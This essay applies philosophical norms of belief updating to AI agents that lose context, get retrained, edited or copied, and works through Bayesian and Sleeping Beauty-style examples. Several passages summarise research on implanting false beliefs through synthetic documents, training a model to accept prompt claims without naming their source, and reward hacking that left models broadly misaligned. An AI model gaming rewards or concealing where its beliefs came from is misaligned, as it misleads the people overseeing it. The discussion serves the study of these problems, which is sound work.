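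An agent that has lost its context is like the driver who already has a ticket. It can't bring the evidence back, so it should have the credences that fit the evidence it has left. Hedden gives the same advice, and on both views the agent's credence in the summary example should be 0.91. The views differ on whether the agent fell short of an ideal when it lost the evidence, which matters more to whoever decides what to erase than to the agent that resumes work.

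Even the ideal may permit losing some information. Carr imagines a coin that is either fair or biased, with a 75% chance of heads if biased, and a believer who starts out thinking the two are equally likely. The believer learns that the coin landed heads, and a colleague learns whether it is biased. The believer can exchange her credences for the colleague's, but she can't know both facts. If she keeps her credences, her expected Brier score over the four possibilities is 0.48. If she exchanges them, it is 0.275, and lower scores are more accurate. If the coin had landed tails, the exchange would have made her expected score worse.

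Carr thinks such exchanges arguably occur only in science fiction, but an agent with a limited context routinely makes similar ones, such as clearing an old log to make room for a more important file. For anyone who accepts these exchanges, Carr offers a more liberal norm, under which an ideally rational agent's credences change only to maximize their expected accuracy. Clearing the log could satisfy this norm if the agent needed the room, but would not if it had plenty.

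### Hlobil's case for norms of reasoning

Hlobil's *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (2015) gives an argument that doesn't depend on forgetting and fits the coding agent well. Suppose the agent believes that the test passed, that a bug would have made it fail, and that it would pass if there were no bug. The agent then concludes that there is no bug. It might reason correctly that a bug would have made the test fail, and the test didn't fail, so there is no bug. Or it might reason that the test would pass if there were no bug, and the test passed, so there is no bug. The second inference commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like inferring from a wet street that it has rained.

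An agent can move from the same earlier beliefs to the same later ones with or without committing a fallacy, but it is less rational if it commits one. Hlobil concludes that some norms govern the transition from one state of belief to another. Hedden could reply that the agent's fault is a bad disposition, which it has at a single time. Hlobil responds that two agents can share the disposition when only one acts on it, and the one that acts on it is still less rational.

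Another reply is that good reasoning matters only because it tends to produce good beliefs. Hlobil imagines a brain implant that stops a person from reasoning but gives her the beliefs that best fit her evidence, and he thinks she would lose something valuable. This intuition seems weaker for a coding agent, whose users mostly want it to be right about the bug.

The best reply is to accept Hlobil's conclusion but limit its scope. He doesn't dispute Hedden's claim that what we ought to believe at one time is independent of our attitudes at other times. His norms govern steps of reasoning, and erasing a context isn't one. They apply to an agent before a reset and to its successor afterwards, but they don't require the successor to agree with its predecessor. The successor may not be able to tell whether its predecessor obeyed the norms, because a summary that reads "there is no bug" could have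 been written either way.

### Notes as memory or testimony

When a fresh instance reads a note from an earlier one, we could think of the note as a memory or as testimony. People normally rely on what they remember without first checking that their memory is sound, but they weigh testimony by how reliable they think the speaker is.

On one account of updating, memory loss makes no fundamental difference to how a believer should update. The account treats a believer as a series of momentary believers, each of which learns from its connections to others. If a momentary believer knows that it comes just after a trustworthy one with the same prior, it can adopt the earlier one's conclusions unchanged, which is why we can usually treat the whole series as one person. Sometimes the conclusions need adjusting. If the earlier believer knew that it was noon, the later one should conclude that it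 is just after noon. Similarly, an agent that reads "all tests pass" should ask whether anyone has changed the program since. Memory loss is another unusual connection between momentary believers, and the later one should treat whatever survives of the earlier credences as information to update on.

This fits Hedden's view that one's own earlier states count as evidence in the same way other people's do. In the summary example, the credence of 0.91 depends only on how likely the word "passed" was if the test passed and if it failed, and calling the summary a memory doesn't change either probability.

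How a reader should use a recorded probability depends on whether the writer had the same prior. Suppose a reader who starts from 0.3 finds a note containing only "probability of a bug: 0.632". If the writer ran on the same weights and also started from 0.3, the reader can adopt the figure. If the writer was another model that started from 0.5, the figure reflects weaker evidence, about 1.7 times as likely with a bug as without one. The reader should then move only to about 0.42.

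A note can also lead an agent to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the agent adopts a credence of 0.632 from the note and then finds a log of a failed test. If the log records a second, independent test, the agent's credence should rise to 0.873. If it records the test the note was based on, the agent's credence should stay at 0.632. Hedden makes the same point about testimony: two speakers' testimony counts for less if they share a source. A note that gives the test result along with the conclusion lets the agent avoid this mistake.

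An agent that treats its notes as testimony will check who wrote them and what the writer had seen. It may skip these checks if it simply treats the notes as memories, which is risky because its files may contain notes from a session running at the same time, and developers can write parts of the transcript themselves. If the note came from an earlier instance with the same weights and a good record of the evidence, the agent can rely on it as readily as a person relies on her memory.

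## Is retraining a change of mind that can be rational or irrational?

A reset removes an agent's evidence but leaves its prior unchanged, whereas retraining can change the prior. Suppose a coding agent used to start each task with a credence of 0.3 that its program contains a certain bug, and after further training it starts with 0.5. A failed test will now raise its credence to 0.8 instead of 0.632, even though its context is the same.

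Developers can change a model's belief by training it on new documents, such as thousands of bug reports, by rewarding some answers and not others, or by editing the stored belief directly. People's opinions change in similar ways. A programmer might grow more suspicious of her code because she studied bug reports, because a colleague flatters her whenever she agrees with him, or because someone slipped a drug into her coffee. We can ask whether she reasoned well from the bug reports, but it makes no sense to ask whether she responded well to the drug.

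Hofweber and colleagues treat all retraining as an outside intervention, something like the drug, so only synchronic norms apply to the result. An agent that assigns probability 0.5 to there being a bug and 0.5 to there being none satisfies the probability axioms, whatever it believed before.

But teachers and textbooks also change people from outside. A more important difference is whether the new credence depends on evidence. If the reports had shown that such bugs are rare, studying them would have made the programmer less suspicious, while the drug would have worked the same way whatever the reports said. Training on accurate documents likewise carries information about the world into the weights. For any claim H and documents D, we can ask whether the retrained model has the credence that the old one should have had after conditioning on D:

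P_after(H) = P_before(H | D)

Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a model that passed this test still wouldn't have revised its own beliefs, because the training procedure changed them. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, raise a related doubt. They see no obvious reason why a few training steps that make one answer more probable should amount to rational revision, since nothing in a model's earlier training required it to revise beliefs as the world changed. But they also cite evidence that models sometimes rely more on sources that have proved informative during fine-tuning, much as a student learns which textbooks to trust.

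### Editing a stored fact

Hase and colleagues also ran an early test of whether changing one of a model's beliefs changes the beliefs that depend on it. They trained a small language model from scratch, so they knew everything it had read. The text described an artificial world built from Wikidata, a public database, in short sentences such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". Some of the world's 100,000 facts depended on others. For example, where a person studied affected their likely occupation. The researchers deliberately made some sentences false, but at least six in ten named the right answer. The model memorized over 90% of the facts.

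The researchers compared the model with a Bayesian program that learned from the same text by counting. The program starts every possible answer at a count of one, adds one for each sentence that supports it, and divides by the total. To predict a person's occupation, it works out how likely each occupation is for graduates of each school, then averages over the schools the person might have attended, weighting each school by its probability. This gives an exact posterior for every question.

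They then edited the model's answer to one question at a time by adjusting its weights in 40 small steps. They gave the Bayesian program the same new answer as evidence, strong enough to raise its credence in that answer to at least 0.95. The table shows the cases where the new answer should also have changed the answer to a dependent question.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
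| Edited fact: agreement with the Bayesian answer | 90% | 100% |
| Dependent fact: agreement with the Bayesian answer | 97% | 1% |
| Dependent fact: average gap from the Bayesian probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same question about someone else: agreement | 91% | 90% |

The edits worked and barely affected the model's beliefs about other people, but the model almost never inferred what followed from the edits. In one case, the researchers changed which university the model linked to Grace Stone Coates. That should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the inference. It didn't even come to rate the sentence stating her new university as true.

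Only part of the 0.59 gap came from the edits, because the gap was already 0.34 before them. Conditionalization also relates a believer's credences to her own earlier ones, and the Bayesian program's earlier credences differed from the model's. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better, since theirs had not learned basic logic.

A smaller example shows which norm such a model breaks. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.1 that Lena studied law and 0.9 that she studied architecture. It gives 0.8 to her being a lawyer if she studied law, and 0.05 if she studied architecture. Its credence that she is a lawyer is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.125. An engineer edits the model to give 0.95 to Lena's having studied law, and nothing else changes. The probability axioms now require its credence that she is a lawyer to be

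0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.7625

but the model still gives 0.125. This breaks a synchronic norm, because its present credences don't fit together. It doesn't matter that an engineer caused the problem. A person whose drugged coffee left her with contradictory beliefs would also have a reason to sort them out.

Now suppose the edit also lowers the model's credence that Lena is a lawyer given that she studied law, from 0.8 to 0.129. The total is again about 0.125, so these credences satisfy the axioms. But a law degree now barely raises the model's credence that Lena is a lawyer, and the model got no evidence for that change. Only a diachronic norm can rule this out. Jeffrey conditionalization, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for uncertain evidence, does so. It says that if experience directly changes only the credence in A, the credences conditional on A and on not-A should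 stay the same. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which the credence in A rises to 1.

Hase and colleagues' results don't show which of these faults their edited model had. To find out, they could have stated the new university in the model's context and then asked it about occupations, which would have revealed its conditional credences.

Even a perfect edit, which raised Lena's chance of being a lawyer to 0.7625, would not have been learning if the model had no evidence for its new belief about her degree. The engineer may have checked the university's records, but the edit gives the model only the conclusion. Hase and colleagues point out that editing requests usually arrive without a source or any other context, so a model has no basis for deciding how far to trust them.

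### Training on documents

Changing the weights doesn't always cause this failure to draw consequences. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared direct editing with training on synthetic documents, which another model writes as though a chosen claim were true. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a model roughly 800 times the size of Hase and colleagues', and 24 false claims, including one that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

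The document-trained models applied the false claims to related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Direct editing often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest. The claims carried over to other tasks less well when the training documents were paraphrases of a single description instead of varied texts.

A model trained on false documents may have updated rationally. Someone who studies from forged textbooks can reason flawlessly and still end up with false beliefs, and the forger is to blame. Resisting some claims may also be rational. Slocum and colleagues found that claims contradicting basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were much harder to implant securely. A believer who conditionalizes would also need more evidence for a claim she starts out thinking almost impossible. But the model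 used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems and then identified it as false when asked to criticize a text. A low credence would have shown up in both tasks, so this looks more like inconsistency than caution.

These experiments measured how often responses fitted a claim, not whether the model's credence rose by the right amount. One danger is that training treats repetition as independent evidence. Suppose a claim starts at 0.01 and a report of it is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report should raise the credence to about 0.083, and three independent reports to 0.88. If all three copy one press release, the credence should stay at 0.083. The 40,000 documents about cakes all came from one description of an imaginary world, but the model had no direct way of detecting that.

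Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, came closer to testing the equation for P_after. They invented 75 news items and wrote 375 questions about their consequences. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model has to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with 3 billion or more parameters did well when the news was in their context, but poorly when the researchers had trained them on it instead. If we treat the in-context answers as the old model's conditional credences, ordinary training changed the models' beliefs too little.

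The best remedy was to show a model the news, have it write questions and answers about it, and then train the model on those questions and answers without the news. In mathematics and coding, the larger models then became nearly as accurate as they were with the news in context. The method works because it trains the new model to reproduce what the old one would have said given the news, which is roughly what conditionalization requires. But the benefit almost disappeared when the training text included the news before the questions and answers, whereas a believer who conditionalizes would learn just as much from either version. The researchers think this happened because the news made the answers unsurprising, so the training had little to correct.

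A model can also learn a fact but fail to retrieve it when asked in a different way. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave two small models identical training on invented facts, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". The first model had previously seen other capitals in five formats, including questions and dialogue, while the second had seen them only as statements. When asked to complete "- Capital of X:", a format new to both, the first model was right 97.7% of the time and the second was never right. Even when every capital in the earlier practice was wrong, that practice raised accuracy on this format from 0 to 64%.

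When a test shows that a belief hasn't spread, the model may have the information but be unable to retrieve it when given the test question. This could explain part of Hase and colleagues' result that their model did not rate its new beliefs as true. It also means the effect of a document depends on earlier training that carried no relevant evidence.

The effects of training on documents can also spread too far. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained models on documents describing AI systems with particular habits, such as promoting themselves. This raised the probability that Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%. Measurements of the model's internal activity showed a weaker distinction between real and made-up things, so the change went beyond its choice of words.

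Documents about a self-promoting AI system are hardly evidence that Harry Potter exists. But a model that is trained on them and then gives 0.55 to his being real and 0.45 to his being fictional still obeys the probability axioms, at least on that question. To say what went wrong, we need to compare its credences before and after training, or accept a stronger standard for credences at a single time, such as Hedden's Uniqueness, on which a body of evidence supports only one credence in a given claim.

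The timing of the training also mattered. When Nutter and colleagues trained an earlier version of the model, from before its chat training, on the same documents and added the resulting weight changes to the finished model, the figure was 25%. A believer who conditionalizes ends up with the same beliefs whatever order the evidence arrives in.

### Training by reward

Whether a reward carries evidence depends on how the person or program giving it decides what to reward. Suppose a rater rewards the answer "yes" 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Learning that "yes" earned a reward should multiply the odds in its favor by nine. If the rater instead rewards any answer that flatters her, the reward is not evidence that the answer is true. The training procedure makes the rewarded answer more likely in both cases. A programmer might notice that her colleague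 is flattering her and discount his praise, but the training procedure has no step that checks why a reward was given and discounts it accordingly.

Even accurate rewards can push a model's apparent credence too far. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.6 in H, and the model earns one point for each correct answer about it. If it says "yes" 60% of the time, its expected score per answer is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 points. If it always says "yes", its expected score is 0.6. Reward training therefore favors always saying "yes", and the model would then have a credence of 1 as measured by Hofweber and colleagues' ratio of assent to dissent. By contrast, a model trained to predict text in which 60% of the answers are "yes" does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.6.

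The model may still have a credence of 0.6 but express it in words, such as "I'm about 60% sure", rather than in its probability of saying "yes". Hase and colleagues note that models can express uncertainty either way, and that training on human feedback has made the probabilities less reliable on some benchmarks. Developers could instead ask the model to state its confidence and penalize it using the Brier score. The expected penalty would then be 0.24 for stating 0.6, compared with 0.4 for stating 1.

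Rewards can also be given without regard to truth. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted a model that would believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt, so that researchers could test how it behaves when it is mistaken about its situation. They first trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in its tag before each document. When given a new false claim and simple questions about it, the original model treated the claim as its own knowledge in 9% of responses, and the trained model did so in 86%. They then added a reward of 1 for acting as if the claim were true without mentioning where it came from, and 0 otherwise.

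The documents and the reward made the model more ready to accept what it reads in the tag, so it draws stronger conclusions from the same words. No evidence about the tag's reliability justified this change to its prior. The reward also discouraged the model from naming its source, which a careful reader would need to judge the claim.

The model might only be pretending to believe in order to get the reward. To test this, Sutradhar and Roger looked for words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the model's internal activity. These words appeared strongly when the original model processed a false claim in the tag, but the trained models processed such claims much like true ones. This is evidence against pretense, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward trained the model directly on one of their measures of belief, so good results on that measure are harder to trust.

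A model's stated opinions about a subject may also fail to affect how it learns. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to earn the reward) as acceptable. The models then described it favorably, so a developer who checked only their stated opinions would have thought the documents had worked. But the models became broadly misaligned when the researchers later rewarded them for reward hacking, apparently because an older association between reward hacking and bad behavior had survived. Telling the models during the reward training that the hacking was acceptable prevented this.

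### What a successor owes its predecessor

Suppose the retrained coding agent starts with a prior of 0.5 that there is a bug, while its predecessor started with 0.3. The retrained agent finds a note in which its predecessor recorded a failed test and a 0.632 probability of a bug. Because their priors differ, the retrained agent can't simply adopt that probability.

Hase and colleagues use the claim that all ravens are black to show how much a prior can matter. Suppose every raven seen so far is black and someone now sees a green apple. She can be certain that all ravens are black if she thinks the apple was the last unobserved object in the world, but she learns almost nothing from it if she thinks there are billions of objects left. We would need to know a model's background beliefs before criticizing it for a surprising conclusion, and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing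 that had checked those beliefs.

How the successor should update depends on why its prior differs from its predecessor's. If it learned from accurate bug reports, the predecessor may have been right to move from 0.3 to 0.5 given the same reports. In that case, the successor should keep its own prior, treat the failed test as new evidence and move to 0.8. But if the training documents included a log of that test, the 0.5 already reflects it, and moving to 0.8 would count the test twice.

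The views from earlier sections differ on what the system should believe if a flattering rater or a direct edit raised the prior to 0.5. If the believer is the thread, or a character that survives the retraining, conditionalization requires it to update as if it had started from 0.3, so its credence after the test should be 0.632. If the believer is the virtual instance, the successor is a new believer and doesn't inherit that requirement. On Hedden's time-slice view, the successor should treat its predecessor's credence like a colleague's and ask which of them has better grounds.

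The successor's history can help answer that. Suppose a training record shows that the successor moved from 0.3 to 0.5 only because raters preferred pessimistic answers. It now has evidence that its starting point doesn't reflect how common bugs are, much as a programmer would if she found out about the drug in her coffee. If it has good reason to think that the predecessor's 0.3 came from real data, it should return to 0.3 and then update on the test. Even a purely synchronic norm can require this, because the record is part of the evidence the successor has now. Without the record, the successor may be unable to tell whether its 0.5 came from studying bug reports or from pleasing raters.

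## What should copies of one system believe?

Copying a system, unlike retraining it, leaves two systems, and they can disagree without either having made a mistake if they see different evidence. Suppose the coding agent has seen one test fail and has a credence of 0.632 that its program contains a bug. A developer then forks the session, and each copy runs another independent test. One copy's test fails, so its credence should rise to 0.873. The other's passes, so its credence should fall back to 0.3.

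Conditionalization gives this answer only if each copy is the same believer as the agent before the fork. The two copies can't both be that agent in the ordinary sense of identity, because they would then be the same believer as each other.

### Identity or continuity

In Hedden's teletransporter case, which has the same structure, a machine replaces Pre with two exact duplicates, Lefty and Righty. Hedden holds that what Lefty should believe depends only on Lefty's current evidence, whether Pre survives as Lefty, Righty, both or neither. The machine gives Lefty all of Pre's credences, but that doesn't show that Lefty is required to keep them.

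Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, suggests keeping the diachronic norm but replacing identity with "epistemic continuity", which is whatever relation makes one state's credences constrain another's. It links each state to its successors at the next moment, and a state can have more than one. Meacham doesn't commit to an account of what makes something a successor, but he is drawn both to ordinary personal identity and to "psychological progression", on which a later state succeeds an earlier one if it is the natural next step for that mind. In most of his examples, he assumes that everyone who results from a split is a successor. On that assumption, both copies of the coding agent would have to update from 0.632.

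Hedden has two objections to replacing identity with psychological continuity. First, continuity comes in degrees, and it is hard to see how a formula could make earlier credences binding to a degree. A threshold above which they bind completely would be arbitrary. Second, beliefs should depend on evidence, and the fact that an earlier state is continuous with one's own is not usually evidence about the question at hand.

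The objection about degrees is weak for an exact copy, which has the same weights and the whole context. It is more serious for a session that resumes from a summary or on a different model. Schwarz (2015), in *Belief update across fission*, suggests why continuity matters by imagining someone who designs intelligent amoebae that regularly divide. The designer would want each new amoeba to make the best use of the information its parent had collected, and could choose an updating rule for that purpose without deciding whether the parent survives.

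Hedden could accept this as advice to designers. Since the failed test is in each copy's context, each copy should also have a credence of 0.632 on his view before it runs its own test. The two approaches rarely differ on ordinary matters such as bugs, but they can differ when a copy asks which copy it is or how many there are.

### Why conditionalization fails for self-locating beliefs

As the earlier clock example showed, conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so it can't make an agent stop believing that it is noon. It also can't give the agent the new belief that it is 12:01. An agent watching an accurate clock at noon has a credence of 0 that it is 12:01. When the clock later shows 12:01, that evidence entails that it is 12:01, so at noon the agent also gave the evidence a probability of 0, and conditionalizing on it would require dividing by 0.

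The problem is that "it is now 12:01" was false for the agent at noon and became true. Conditionalization tells a believer how to narrow down a fixed set of possibilities, but the agent has moved from one position in the world to another. Meacham and Schwarz both add a step that allows for this movement. Let "next A" mean that A will be true of one's successor. The new rule is then

P1(A) = P0(next A | next E)

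At noon, the agent was certain that its successor would see the clock show 12:01 and that the time would then be 12:01. So when the clock changes, the agent should be certain that the time is 12:01. The rule also applies when the agent loses track of time. If it stops watching the clock and thinks its next message is equally likely to arrive at 12:05 or 12:10, it should give each time a credence of 0.5 when the message arrives.

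This rule works as long as each state has one successor. But an agent that knows it is about to be forked is certain that it will have one successor who is the first copy and another who is the second. Under the rule, each copy would then have to be certain both that it is the first and that it is the second. To avoid this, the rule has to divide the agent's credence between the copies, and there is more than one way to do so.

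### One instance or two

Suppose a developer saves a session and then tosses a fair coin. One instance resumes the session if the coin lands heads, and two identical instances resume it if the coin lands tails. The saved conversation explains this arrangement, but an instance can't tell from it how the coin landed or whether it is the first instance or the second. What credence should an instance have in heads?

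Before the toss, the agent had a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails. One method keeps these credences and splits the 0.5 for tails equally between the two instances that tails would produce. The other gives each of the three possible instances 0.5, then scales these credences down so that they sum to 1 instead of 1.5.

| Possibility | Splitting the credence | Scaling down |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and I am the only instance | 1/2 | 1/3 |
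| Tails, and I am the first | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and I am the second | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The credence in heads is therefore 1/2 or 1/3. Now suppose the instance learns that it is the first, counting the only instance on heads as the first. This rules out the last row. If it split its credence, its new credence in heads is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

and if it scaled down, it is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2

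This is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) discussed in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Elga argued that when Beauty wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3. David Lewis replied in 2001 that it should be 1/2, rising to 2/3 if she learns that it is Monday.

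### The case for 1/3

Halpern (2006) sets out Elga's two-step argument in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*. Applied to instances, the first step is that an instance that learns it is the first should be equally confident of heads and tails, because the first instance runs however the coin lands. The developer could even start it before tossing the coin. The second step is that, if the coin landed tails, an instance has no more reason to think it is the first than the second. The three possibilities (first with heads, first with tails, and second with tails) are therefore equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/3.

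In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga defends a general version of the second step. When Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, he should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original.

Frequencies also seem to support 1/3 if we count instances rather than experiments. If the developer repeats the experiment 1,000 times, about 500 instances will run after heads and about 1,000 after tails, so about a third will run after heads. But as Halpern points out, the coin still lands heads in half of the experiments.

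### The case for 1/2

The agent knew before the toss that at least one instance would read exactly this text, so reading it seems to be no evidence about the coin. Meacham develops this idea into his Learning Principle, which is roughly that a believer's present credence in a claim about the world should lie within the range of credences her updating rule might give her next. Scaling down violates this principle because the credence in heads is certain to fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

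Confidence in heads can fall much further. In an example of Halpern's, heads has a probability of 0.99, but Beauty wakes 9,900 times if the coin lands tails. If a developer started 9,900 instances on tails, each would have to go from 99% confidence in heads to 99% confidence in tails, even though it had known all along that at least one instance would run.

But 1/2 also has a strange consequence. Suppose the developer starts the first instance, tells it that it is the first, and only then tosses the coin to decide whether to start a second. If the instance splits its credence, it should be 2/3 confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. Schwarz accepts this result for a similar case, but it is at least as hard to believe as the fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

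Halpern avoids it by distinguishing Beauty's credence in heads given that it is Monday from the credence she would have on learning that it is Monday. In his model, if nobody tells Beauty the day, her credence in heads is 1/2, and her credence in heads given that it is Monday is 2/3. If someone tells her as she wakes that it is Monday, her credence in heads is 1/2. Halpern gets this result by asking which complete histories of the experiment contain a moment like the present one. A heads history and a tails history can both contain a moment at which Beauty hears that it is Monday, so hearing it doesn't favor either.

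This method has trouble with a case that Meacham describes using black and white rooms. Suppose the single instance on heads receives file A or file B at random, while on tails one instance receives A and the other receives B. Some instance receives A in every tails history but in only half of the heads histories, so when an instance reads A, the method lowers its credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Reading B would lower it by the same amount, so its credence falls whatever it reads, which was the objection to scaling down. Schwarz includes Halpern's method among those with this fault. Splitting the credence avoids it. The instance gives 1/4 to "heads and A" and 1/4 to "tails and A", so its credence in heads stays at 1/2 when it reads A.

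We might try to settle the matter by asking which credence would be most accurate. Let c be an instance's credence in heads, and measure its error by the squared distance from the truth. If we average the errors of the instances in each experiment, the expected error is

½(1 − c)² + ½c²

which is lowest when c is 1/2. If we add the errors up instead, a mistake on tails counts twice, and the expected total is

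½(1 − c)² + c²

which is lowest when c is 1/3. Schwarz prefers averaging, because a group of people who share a mistaken belief doesn't get closer to the truth when one of them leaves. That is a good reason if the aim is accurate belief. A developer may have other aims, however. If every instance that wrongly expects heads sends a customer an incorrect email, two instances will send two. (Bets on the coin raise the same problem of how to count.)

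### Copies of uncertain origin

Meacham and Schwarz agree about the coin, but they divide credence differently when an instance is unsure which of several existing sessions it belongs to. Suppose two identical running sessions both contain a message saying that a developer is about to fork exactly one of them. Each has a credence of 1/2 that it is the one the developer will fork. After the fork there are three identical instances.

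Meacham's rule holds fixed an agent's credence in each way the world might be, and adjusts its credences about its own position to fit. Here, the instances have no relevant uncertainty about the world, so the rule gives 1/3 to each of the three positions. An instance's confidence that it came from the forked session therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although it has learned nothing that favors that session. Schwarz makes this objection with a more complicated case involving three planets. On his rule, an instance divides its credence in each earlier state among that state's successors, so it gives 1/4 to being each of the two copies and 1/2 to being the unforked session.

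Schwarz points out that such a case conflicts with Elga's principle, which would treat the three positions equally. It also seems to conflict with Uniqueness, Hedden's claim that any body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief. Suppose the developer creates a new instance with no predecessor and gives it the same text as the others. It has no earlier credences to divide, so it might reasonably treat the three positions equally, while a genuine successor should not. Schwarz accepts that perfectly rational agents with the same priors and evidence may disagree in this way. Schwarz's *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025) argues more generally that norms on how beliefs change can require beliefs out of proportion to the evidence.

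A language model couldn't follow both recommendations, because its credence depends only on its weights and its context, and these are the same whether an earlier instance wrote the transcript or a developer made it up. So whatever an ideal successor should believe, the developer has to choose a single response to that text. This favors a synchronic norm in practice, because the model can only respond to the evidence it currently has.

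### Copies and repeated runs

Sleeping Beauty's two wakings come one after the other. In the closest equivalent for an AI system, a developer runs the saved session once on heads, and on tails runs it, erases everything that happened, and runs it again. On Meacham's default notion of continuity, an instance's credence in heads can depend on whether the two runs on tails are simultaneous or successive, which seems odd.

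In the simultaneous case, both instances are successors of the saved session, and splitting the credence gives 1/2. In the successive case, the second run's predecessor is the end of the first run. An instance doesn't know which predecessor it has, so Meacham lets its credences be any mixture of what the rule prescribes for each predecessor. The only requirement is that "heads, first run" and "tails, first run" get the same credence. If the two runs on tails are also equally likely, all three possibilities get 1/3.

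Meacham notes that psychological progression would treat the two cases alike, and this notion seems to suit language models better. After the erasure, the second run starts from the saved session, and its context contains nothing from the end of the first. In *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, Schwarz similarly treats Beauty's situation as a possible split, since any change she makes to her beliefs between Sunday and Monday will also determine her beliefs on Tuesday. This treatment leads to a credence of 1/2 in heads.

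Schwarz has also argued that the answer depends on whether there are any genuinely diachronic norms, as he explains in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*. If there are, 1/2 is the most plausible answer, because Beauty's credence on Sunday constrains her credence when she wakes. If there aren't, the answer is 1/3. If he is right, someone who accepts Hedden's time-slice view should probably also accept 1/3.

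### Halpern's conditions for Reflection

Anyone planning to run an agent for a long time may want to know when its present credences should agree with those it expects to have later. Halpern, a computer scientist, studies a weaker form of Reflection that he calls the Generalized Reflection Principle. It requires a believer's present credence in H to lie between the lowest and highest credences she might have in H at a given later time. He shows that the principle holds for any believer who satisfies two conditions.

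- **Synchrony.** The believer always knows what time it is. More exactly, any two situations that she can't tell apart occur at the same time.
- **Perfect recall.** The believer's present state preserves the whole sequence of states she has been through, so any two situations that she can't tell apart have the same history from her point of view.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the things she might have learned by a given time are mutually exclusive and cover every case. Her present credence is then the average of her possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, as in the earlier example of the martingale property. It therefore can't lie outside the range of those later credences.

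Without perfect recall, the principle fails even if the believer always knows the time. In Halpern's example, someone sees a coin land heads and knows that in a year she will have forgotten the result. Her credence in heads is 1 now and will be 1/2 then. Similarly, a coding agent with a credence of 0.632 that there is a bug may know that a reset will return that credence to 0.3.

Halpern uses an example from the philosophical literature to show what can happen without synchrony. A prisoner has two clocks, one an hour ahead of the other. He knows that one is right and thinks each is equally likely to be. He also knows the lights will go out at midnight if a fair coin landed heads and stay on if it landed tails. He forgets nothing. What will his credence in heads be at 11:30?

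If the slower clock is right, the clocks will read 11:30 and 12:30, and the light will be on. He can then rule out only one possibility, that it is 12:30 and the coin landed heads. Three equally likely possibilities remain, and heads is true in one of them, so his credence in heads will be 1/3. If the faster clock is right, the clocks will read 10:30 and 11:30. It can't yet be midnight, so his credence will still be 1/2. His expected credence at 11:30 is therefore

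½ × 1/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 5/12

or about 0.417, although his credence now is 0.5. He violates the martingale property without making any mistake, because he won't be able to tell when it is 11:30.

The prisoner's present credence still lies within the range from 1/3 to 1/2. Halpern proves that, for believers with perfect recall, this weaker requirement holds even without synchrony if they use his method of assigning probabilities, which gives Beauty a credence of 1/2 in heads. It can fail if they use the method that gives 1/3, because Beauty's credence in heads then falls whatever happens. He counts this in favor of his method.

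A developer can bring an agent closer to these conditions by putting the time in every request and keeping complete records. But two simultaneous copies could read the same time and the same records, so a developer who wants each copy to know which one it is also has to number them. Halpern's model gives each agent exactly one state at any moment, so the result doesn't cover simultaneous copies unless we treat them as separate agents.

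### Merging two instances

Instances that have worked separately can later pool what they found. Suppose two instances start with even odds that a fault lies in a program's parser, the part that reads its input. One finds evidence that is four times as likely if the fault is there as if it isn't, so its credence rises to 4/5, or 0.8. The other finds independent evidence with a ratio of 3 to 1, so its credence rises to 3/4, or 0.75. A third instance then reads both sets of notes. Ratios for independent evidence multiply, so its odds should be 12 to 1 and its credence should be

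12 / 13 ≈ 0.923

Averaging the two credences gives 0.775, which is lower than the first instance's credence even though the second instance's evidence also pointed to the parser.

Averaging can also miss a conclusion that the instances' combined evidence proves. Suppose the fault is equally likely to be in the parser, the cache or the database. One instance rules out the database, and the other rules out the parser. Each now has a credence of 1/2 that the fault is in the cache, so any average of the two is also 1/2. But the two findings together show that the fault must be in the cache.

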